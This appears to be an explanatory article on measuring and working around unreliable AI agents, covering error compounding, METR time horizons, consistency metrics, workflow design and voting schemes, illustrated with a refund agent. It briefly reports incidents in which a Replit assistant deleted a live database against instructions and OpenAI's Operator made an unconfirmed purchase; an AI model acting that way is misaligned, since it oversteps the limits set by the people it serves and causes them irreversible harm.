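# Redesigning work around unreliable AI agents instead of making the agents reliable

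## What the reliability tail is and how to measure it

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. For example, an agent handling a refund might read a customer's message, look up the order, compare it with the shop's policy, send the money back and write to the customer, whereas a chatbot that only explains the policy is not an agent. Firms already use agents for customer service, programming and research, but the agents still fail at some tasks, and it is hard to predict which. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people around the world about AI, unreliability was the worry they raised most often.

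The reliability tail is the set of rare, varied failures that remain once an agent handles the common cases well. After some weeks of tuning, the refund agent copes with the ordinary request, for one unopened item bought last week and paid for by card. It still fails on odd cases. An order may have gone out in two parcels, or a customer may have paid half with a gift card or posted the return on the last permitted day in a different time zone. Occasionally the order lookup times out and the agent treats the empty reply as "no such order". Each of these cases is rare and they have little in common, but together they may make up a few per cent of all requests.

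The shop can try to close the tail, which means using a better model, more training or clearer instructions to stop the agent from failing on the odd cases. Or it can adapt, which means accepting that the agent will keep failing and changing the task, the checks, the interface or the conditions of use so that the agent is useful anyway.

To adapt its refund process, the shop might split the job into looking up, deciding and paying so that staff can check each step separately (decomposition). Before any money moves, work might stop at a checkpoint until a person, a program or another model has checked the decision. The checkpoint's catch rate is the share of wrong results it stops. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context and tools, runs the checks and handles recovery. The shop may also let the agent act only on single-item orders under £50. Those conditions are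 the operating domain (in driving, the operational design domain), and the fallback is whatever happens to an order outside them, such as a transfer to a clerk.

None of this makes the agent better at handling gift cards, and it can hide failures. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop logs the case as closed. This is a displaced failure, meaning a failure or burden that moves to staff, customers or third parties and no longer appears in the agent's own record. Redesigning work also affects some arguments about AI safety, which treat agents' poor performance on long, independent work as a safety margin, a gap between what a system can do and what it would need to do to cause serious harm. If firms can get long jobs out of an agent that still fails, the agent's unaided success rate is a poor guide to that gap.

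### How small errors add up

Suppose a refund takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If every step has to succeed and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct refund is 0.99 to the power 10, or about 90%. Under these assumptions, a task of *H* steps with per-step reliability *r* succeeds with probability *r* to the power *H*. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps and to about 37% at 100. To finish 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, the agent needs to be about 99.99% reliable per step, which is one error in ten thousand steps.

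The formula can err in either direction. Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. Errors are also often correlated: they share a cause, so they occur together or recur on every retry, which makes retrying nearly useless. An agent that misreads the returns policy may get six steps wrong in one run and none in the next. Errors clustered this way spoil fewer runs than the same number spread evenly.

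Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the compounding directly on artificial tasks of varying length. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each node to find the next. Seven of the nine models never failed at two links, but no model succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at four links, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at sixteen, so a test that stopped at four would have missed the decline. The models are old and mostly small, and the tasks are puzzles, so the exact figures are useless for judging a current agent, but the shape of the decline is more informative. Geometric decline was the best of three candidate descriptions in 28 of 36 pairings of model and task. But in the longer runs, accuracy per step also fell, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which a fixed *r* cannot account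 for.

### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Steps are hard to count in real work, so researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the standard measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs. A 50% success rate is rarely enough for deployers, so the useful quantity is the horizon at 99% or higher. Calculating that from the 50% horizon requires a theory of how success falls as tasks get longer.

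*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model based on the hazard rate from survival analysis, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success decays exponentially with task length, and the agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

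Under a constant hazard, the horizon for a success rate *p* is the half-life times ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). For 99%, that is about 1/69 of the half-life, so an agent with a half-life of 8 hours is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and adopted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, a two-parameter curve in which the hazard can rise or fall with time. A shape parameter of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a value below 1 means it falls as the task goes on. Every model's shape parameter was below 1, mostly near 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. As models improved, their hazard shrank at all task lengths, but the shape parameter hardly changed.

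If the half-life is held fixed, a falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than the half-life but lowers it on shorter tasks, because more of the failures come early. The following figures apply the two formulas to the same 8-hour half-life.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 73 minutes |
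| 90% | 73 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds | half a second |

The half-second estimate is a poor basis for planning because it comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the tasks anyone has tested. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord slightly favours the Weibull but concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

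The inference itself also has a problem, because a pooled success curve can suggest that an agent gets steadier as it goes on even when its hazard on each kind of task is constant. Suppose half of a set of one-hour tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. The agent succeeds on half of the tasks overall. If the tasks take two hours and each kind's hazard stays the same, success falls to 81% on the easy tasks and 1% on the hard ones, or 41% overall. A constant hazard for the whole set would have given 25%. The pooled rate is higher because nearly all the two-hour successes come from easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

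In November, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no log-logistic or Weibull time-horizon curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs can help. In the example, suppose the agent tries every one-hour task twice. Both attempts succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. This equals the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks, which indicates a constant hazard. The hazard rises during a task if the double-success rate instead matches the single-run rate on tasks less than twice as long, and falls if the matching tasks are more than twice as long.

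Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, 41,629 in an older release and 24,008 in a newer one. No model showed a falling hazard at the usual 95% level. Comparing runs from separate batches suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older release. It did so for three of five in the newer release, but the effect disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with properly timed human attempts. The test assumes that runs are independent, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. METR's data cannot be used to check the last assumption, because no task appears in them at two lengths. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* does not make that assumption. It treats human time as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's Elo score, rather than as a period over which hazard accumulates.

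Neither Ord's evidence for a falling hazard nor Zhao's failure to find one settles whether the hazard falls. Anyone who needs a figure for 99% reliability will have to measure it on short tasks, because the theory does not provide one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. If that holds for other work, replacing half-hour tasks with five-minute ones may improve reliability less than any of the smooth curves imply, though the study compared different tasks, not pieces of one task.

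### METR's current horizons

METR's 50% time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and closer to every four months recently. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were still hard for the model. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

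METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgement than on work where a program could check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

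METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could dominate the result. Even the 50% figures depend on how long the human testers took. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while leaving the doubling time almost unchanged. This makes the trend more certain than the horizon lengths, which are what a deployer needs.

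Real work also looks harder than the test suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents finished, without human help, 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments that would take four to eight hours, the estimate was 35%, up from 13%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate ranged from 79% for watching over training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

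*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with a reconstruction of where METR's chart would stand. The reconstruction extrapolates from a general index of model capability and puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which are roughly 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios deserve little weight, because the 26.7 hours was not measured and because, in an objection Naam takes up, some real assignments are impossible. Still, OpenAI's success rates alone are reason enough for a deployer not to read an error rate from METR's chart, and a shop that wants to know how often its refund agent fails has to test it on refunds.

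### What a deployer has to measure

The shop has to run the same requests several times to learn whether the agent always fails on certain requests or sometimes fails on any of them. Running a few hundred past requests once each and counting the correct results doesn't show this. An agent that gets 90% right might always succeed on 90% of the requests and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 90% chance of success on every request.

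Researchers report the result as pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. (Pass@k is the chance that at least one does.) Pass^5 is still 90% for the first agent but drops to 59% for the second. METR's runs fall between these extremes. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao cites a further analysis of the same data, which found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in four out of four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one.

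Running the same refund request through the agent several times shows what kind of failure the shop has, even though a customer makes the request only once. When every attempt fails, the problem is in the case itself, and if such cases share a recognisable feature, the shop can keep them away from the agent. Mixed results come from the agent's own variability. Running a request twice and comparing the answers may catch some of these failures, but the variability is also unfair, because two customers with the same claim can get different answers.

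Failures need to be counted by severity, because an average treats a clumsy apology the same as a refund paid to the wrong account. Rabanser and colleagues mention two incidents in which a single action did the damage: an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. For the refund agent, a sensible record would separate wrong words from wrong amounts, and split the wrong amounts into those the shop can recover and those it cannot.

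The agent's confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If the agent is well calibrated, 80% of the decisions it marks as 80% sure are right. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that marks every request "90% sure" and gets 90% of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help the shop find the bad refunds.

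All of these measurements need many trials because failures are rare. Suppose the agent handles 300 test requests without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05. So the test cannot exclude a rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. The shop therefore needs 3,000 clean trials to support a claim of one failure in a thousand, and 30,000 to support the one-in-ten-thousand error rate per step that a 100-step task requires.

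The trials also have to be independent and representative of real traffic. Running 60 requests five times each gives 300 runs but only 60 distinct cases. For failures that depend on the request rather than varying from run to run, the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 5% than 1%.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the fullest attempt to take these measurements across models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They split reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure has serious consequences.

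| Dimension | What the metrics cover | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost | Does the same claim get the same answer every time? |
| Robustness | Success under tool faults; under changed data formats; under reworded requests | Does "send my money back" work as well as "I'd like a refund"? |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines them | Does low confidence mark the wrong decisions? |
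| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the breaches are | How often does the wrong sum go out, and how large is the error? |

The study took its tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant problems, at three levels of difficulty, that involve web browsing, files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with refunds, booking changes and cancellations, so it is similar to the running example. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

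Every model ran every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the data's format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model checked the transcripts for broken rules.

Over two years of releases, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Some aspects improved more than the average. Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in the Claude models. Recent models broke rules much less often, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund. Injected tool faults and changed formats did little harm to most models,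 but rewording the request, surprisingly, did more.

Outcome consistency stayed low, and even models that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and costs varied widely from run to run, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more because they know more ways to attempt a task. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though here too accuracy had improved more than reliability.

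Discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

The consistency score averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate over the five runs of each task. An agent that grants a valid refund three times out of five scores 0.04 on that task, while one that grants it every time or refuses it every time scores 1. A high score therefore means only that the agent's results are repeatable, and you also need accuracy to tell whether they are correct. The study deliberately leaves safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of cases, at half the maximum severity, still scores 0.99 on the study's combined safety measure.

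The paper lists several limits. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each ran with a single harness, so another harness could give a different profile. The language model that judged safety makes mistakes, and the choice and weighting of metrics are matters of judgement. Setting randomness to zero may make the agents look better than they would in practice, since some do their best work with it higher. One can add sample size to the list. By the rule of three, an agent that never failed on the 26 customer-service tasks could still have a true failure rate of about 11% on requests of that kind. The study can be used to compare models and track improvement, but it cannot show that any of them is safe to issue refunds unsupervised.

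It compares results on the full τ-bench with results on the 26 sound tasks. Calibration improved more than almost any other measure on the sound tasks, because faulty answer keys in the full set had marked correct, confident decisions as wrong and made the agents look overconfident. A company that tests its agent against clerks' past decisions, some of them mistaken, will have the same problem.

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in how easy they are to work around. A firm can plan for an agent that fails on a fixed and identifiable set of requests, but planning is much harder if the failures change on every run. Perfect accuracy would remove this problem, since a model that is always right is also consistent and perfectly calibrated, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that this applies only at the limit.

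### Why discrimination matters most for adaptation

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong. The shop has enough staff to review 200, so it sends them the 200 on which the agent was least confident. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, those 200 contain about 20 of the errors. About 80 remain among the 800 requests that nobody reviews, so the error rate there is still 10%. If the agent is equally accurate but its confidence is a good enough guide that the 200 reviewed requests contain 80 of the errors, only 20 remain among the other 800, a rate of 2.5%.

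Calibration alone cannot produce that difference. The shop can use it to predict about 100 errors and help set a budget, but not to decide where to look for them.

Excluding or escalating the cases an agent is likely to get wrong requires a signal that identifies them before any money is paid out. That signal can be a confidence score, a clerk's judgment, or a rule based on a visible feature, such as "no orders with gift cards", which works well if the failures are concentrated in those orders. The Princeton results suggest that agents are getting better at providing the signal themselves in structured work like airline service, but not in open-ended work like GAIA's tasks. That is a reason to make the work more structured before relying on the agent to ask for help.

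## Narrowing the task and fixing the order of steps

A shop that cannot trust its agent with a whole refund has to decide how much of the job to give the agent, and whether staff or the agent will set the order of the steps, before it adds any checks. These choices are separate, so the shop might let the agent investigate a claim in whatever order it chooses but leave the payment to a clerk. Or it might let the agent handle everything from the first email to the payment, but only in a sequence that the shop has written down.

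In a fixed workflow, people write the sequence of steps and an ordinary program calls the model at set points. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of what automated judges miss when they grade agents, contains a procedure that would suit the shop. Before any money moves, the agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount, or escalates if the customer is not eligible, and tells the customer only what the records support. A program can enforce most of this by blocking the payment system until it has the result of an eligibility check, and by copying the amount from that result so that the model never types it. The model still does the parts that need language, such as judging whether "the zip went after two wears" describes a fault.

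An agent that plans freely has the same tools and goal as the workflow, but it chooses its next action after each result, so it fails differently. Suppose an order went out in two parcels. The workflow looks up one delivery date, because its author only thought of one, and makes the same mistake for every such customer until somebody adds a branch. The free agent may notice the second parcel and look up its date too, but on another run it may pay before reading the policy.

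*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on assigning customs codes to goods, summarizes the practitioners' case for workflows. When the stages are stable and known in advance, a workflow varies less from run to run, is easier to debug and keeps costs under tighter control. Customs classification fits this description very well because the tariff is already divided into chapters, headings and subheadings. Refunds fit it fairly well, except for unusual cases. Open-ended research is a poor fit because each finding changes what to look up next.

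Some designs fall in between. *LedgerAgent* (2026) leaves the conversation free but uses code to check each action that would change a record. In one example, a customer who paid with a gift card asks for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard. The model proposes this refund, but a coded rule checks it against the order's payment history and blocks it. The model then explains the policy and resubmits the refund to the gift card. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) sends only difficult requests through a structured workflow, which splits a combined return and order change into parts and confirms each one separately. *Compiled AI* (2026) instead has a model write the workflow's business logic once, as code inside pre-validated templates, and that code then handles each case. The paper's rationale is that many office processes take intelligence to design but not to repeat.

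### What teams with deployed agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot. All 20 interviewed teams also had real users, and 14 were in full production.

Most of these systems had limited autonomy. In the survey, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than 5. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which people had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. That agent migrates code to new versions of Spark, a data-processing engine, in a sandbox where automated tests check the result before anything reaches the live system.

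A job with a step limit can still be large, and some of the workflows ran to more than 20 subtasks. The teams said they limited steps because the problems were difficult, the model's planning was unpredictable and each extra step took time. They commonly set a hard cap on steps or model calls by rule of thumb. One team, mainly to save time, had built a database that stored the right tool calls for each type of request. Its system could find the closest match and run the stored calls without planning.

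The system that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment follows a fixed order. It looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works through each stage by itself, but it cannot skip one or pursue a different goal. A fixed order seems especially sensible here because the team learns slowly whether the agent was right, through financial losses or delays to a patient's approval.

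Another team narrowed the task instead. Its agent diagnoses incidents in live computer systems but has read-only access. It writes bug reports and proposes a plan of action, which engineers carry out. Under the same restriction, the refund agent would investigate and recommend, and a clerk would pay. The agent would make as many mistakes as before, but the clerk would have a chance to catch each one before paying. How much that helps depends on how well the clerk spots bad recommendations.

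Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, that company policy affected who agreed to talk, and that the survey probably reached people close to the researchers' networks. The step figures come from only 60 systems, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%.

The study includes no failed projects for comparison, which is a bigger problem for a deployer. It shows that teams with working agents restrict them, but not that the restrictions made the agents work. Step counts were higher when the researchers included prototypes and research systems, and they interpret this as a sign that teams tighten control as they approach deployment. That is plausible, but they compared different systems at different stages rather than following any one system over time.

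### Whether the limits have loosened

The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well over a year old. One would expect teams with better models to give their agents more freedom. Newer evidence partly supports this, mostly for programming.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem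 to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

Across Anthropic's public interface, which serves many kinds of agent, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications without access to any later review in customers' own systems.

Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is similarly split between heavy and ordinary users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for a total of 2.5 hours. Outside the company, the median user ran it much less and only occasionally, though use by the heaviest users was growing substantially.

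There is less evidence outside programming. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses monitoring data from more than a thousand of its customers, up to March 2026. In 59% of requests to agents, the application made only one service call, and in 18% it made three or more. A Dynatrace survey cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) found that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make in large enterprises, and that about half of agent projects there are still trials. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier.

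None of these sources counts the steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, so they cannot show whether the 68% has fallen. At most, they suggest that some experienced programmers now give agents much more autonomy, while the typical run is still short and usually has a person nearby.

### Voting on every step

Cutting a job into small steps also lets several agents attempt the same step and a program compare their answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move makes the attempt fail.

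MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent. The agent receives only the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The program passes both to the next agent, so no agent has to keep track of hundreds of thousands of earlier moves.

For every move, the program asks for several independent answers and counts identical ones as votes. It stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and asks again. A model that reasons at such length about moving one disk has usually got confused. In the team's tests, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter answers around one time in a thousand.

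Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To derive the formula, we can swap the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, which gives a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The probabilities of the two sequences differ only because the *k* surplus votes are right in one and wrong in the other, so the odds of a right result against a wrong one are p^k to (1 − p)^k. For a task of *s* steps, the formula raised to the power *s* gives the probability that every step is right.

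At *p* = 0.99, a single agent has practically no chance of getting through a million steps without a mistake. Voting changes that quickly.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong result on one step | Chance that a million steps are all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
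| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Increasing the lead from three to four raises the chance of success from about a third to near certainty. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. But the steps have to be small, because if each agent produced a block of moves, two votes would match only if the whole block matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with *k* fixed, blocks of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves at *p* = 0.99, and blocks of 1,000 about 23,000 times as much.

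The team ran the full puzzle with *k* = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model even then, and every move was correct. The model's error rate per move was well below 1%, so a lead of three was enough.

### Where voting stops working

Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose the refund policy allows 30 days from delivery, and on one awkwardly worded clause the model counts from the order date 60% of the time. Then *p* is 0.4, and the right answer wins the vote only 23% of the time at *k* = 3 and under 2% at *k* = 10. Raising *k* makes the wrong answer more likely to win. One such step makes the whole process likely to fail at any *k*, however reliable the other steps are.

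MAKER once came fairly close to accepting a wrong move. The program settled most moves in a handful of votes, but move 10,241 took 18. In the published samples, the wrong answers came from reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so that the largest disk looked like the top one. Two groups of wrong votes had the same illegal move but different resulting positions, and the program counted them separately because it combined only exact matches. When the team drew more samples, the right answer's lead kept growing. If the misreading had been more common, the wrong answer would have won and nothing in the system would have flagged it.

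Throwing away malformed and overlong answers helped mainly with this kind of shared error. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Without the filter, it happened much more often.

Shared errors are probably the larger part of the problem for the refund agent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of METR's tasks and found that in most sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Voting does not help when every attempt fails. Bad inputs can also cause shared errors. If the order lookup times out and returns nothing, five agents reading the same empty reply will all conclude that the order does not exist.

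MAKER also requires somebody to know the steps in advance. The researchers gave every agent a correct strategy, and a short program could have solved the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test execution and left planning to future work. In an early extension, agents also voted on how to split up a problem. This version multiplied five-digit numbers without error and was about 95% accurate on six-digit ones, but multiplication is still far from handling a complaint from a customer who changes their mind partway through.

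The shop could use part of this method by having agents vote on whether a claim is eligible and how much to refund, since both questions have short answers that a program can compare. The vote would have to come before payment, because five agents can propose a refund but only one should send it. Voting wouldn't work for replies to customers, because no two are worded the same. If the ten steps of a refund were independent and each 99% reliable, requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes would raise the refund's success rate from 90% to 99.9% for about twice the model cost. Voting is therefore cheap to try, even if shared errors take away much of the gain.

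### Fixed plans and free planning compared

Most business tasks lie between the puzzle and open-ended research, because people know the usual steps but not every case. Two controlled comparisons on customer-service procedures led to opposite conclusions about how tightly a program should control such work.

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. One version of each agent had the whole procedure in its prompt, with all the tools. The other was given one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and a program picked the next step by checking what the tools had returned. A conversation scored zero if the agent made an extra tool call, missed one or made one out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of details the agent had entered correctly.

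| Situation | GPT-4o, whole procedure | GPT-4o, one step at a time | GPT-4o mini, whole procedure | GPT-4o mini, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Customer leaves out information | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

With these two models, the fixed structure made no difference when everything went well. It helped when something went wrong, because the agents given the whole procedure often carried on after a failed lookup or without a required detail, whereas the step-by-step agents stopped. The smaller model with the structure scored higher overall (0.65) than the larger one without it (0.56). The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs this design in its clients' contact centres. The scoring also favours the design somewhat, since an agent that sensibly retried a failed lookup would presumably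 have scored zero.

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They used LangGraph, a framework for building workflows, to feed the model one step at a time, and compared this with putting the entire procedure in the prompt. Each version handled 200 simulated conversations in each of three areas. The step-by-step version failed on 24% of travel bookings, 9% of technical support calls and 17% of insurance claims, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% for the version with the entire procedure in the prompt. The latter cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation, because every call to the model included the full procedure.

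A Claude model graded the conversations and could have favoured Claude's freer style, so GPT-4.1 graded them all again. In the second grading, the whole-procedure version lost almost all of its advantage in naturalness but still did better on task completion, accuracy and consistency.

The age of the models probably explains part of the disagreement. *PolicyGuide* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which even strong models struggled to follow a workflow supplied by researchers. The two programs also chose the next step differently. Balaji and colleagues' program tested a field in the data, such as whether the risk level was acceptable. The LangGraph version had the model pick a branch, which added a model call and another chance of error at every fork. The LangGraph conversations also involved no tools, so the failed lookups that caused problems in *Beyond IVR* could not happen. Dennis and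 colleagues accept that work with tools, or with weaker models, may still benefit from outside control. For refunds, the two results together favour showing a current model the whole procedure but using code to choose the branch when the choice depends on recorded facts, such as the delivery date or the payment method.

In both experiments, people wrote the procedure in advance, and the comparison was between having a program follow it and having the model follow it. *ControlScope* (2026) comes closer to testing free planning. Agents that kept their original plan solved 13 of 20 tasks. They solved 15 or 16 when a reasoning model could revise the plan along the way, but only 10 to 13 when a faster model could. Compared with keeping the original plan, the best run with revision gained four tasks and lost one, a difference that could easily be chance. If the pattern holds, letting a model replan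 is worthwhile only if the model is good at it.

Simply writing the plan down may bring part of the benefit. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave agents the same 12 tasks twice, once with brief, vague instructions and once with exact file paths and formats. The agents passed more of the test's checkpoints with the exact instructions, without significantly more steps or cost.

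### When the pieces are too small

Each additional step in a task adds a handoff where errors can enter. Suppose the shop splits a refund into ten steps that never fail, but each of the nine handoffs loses or garbles something 1% of the time. Only 91% of refunds would come out right, and testing each step alone would not reveal the errors. With three larger steps and two handoffs, 98% would come out right, provided the larger steps also never failed.

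In one of Dennis and colleagues' failed conversations, the model put an insurance claim in the wrong category at the start. It then followed the instructions for each later step correctly, but asked the wrong questions and reached the wrong decision on coverage. In another, a travel agent asked the same question three times. Insurance conversations took 26 turns on average with the workflow, compared with 19 when the model could see the whole procedure. The paper also blames the workflow for mistaking a budget per person for a group total, but this example is weaker because the simulated customer had first called the budget a total.

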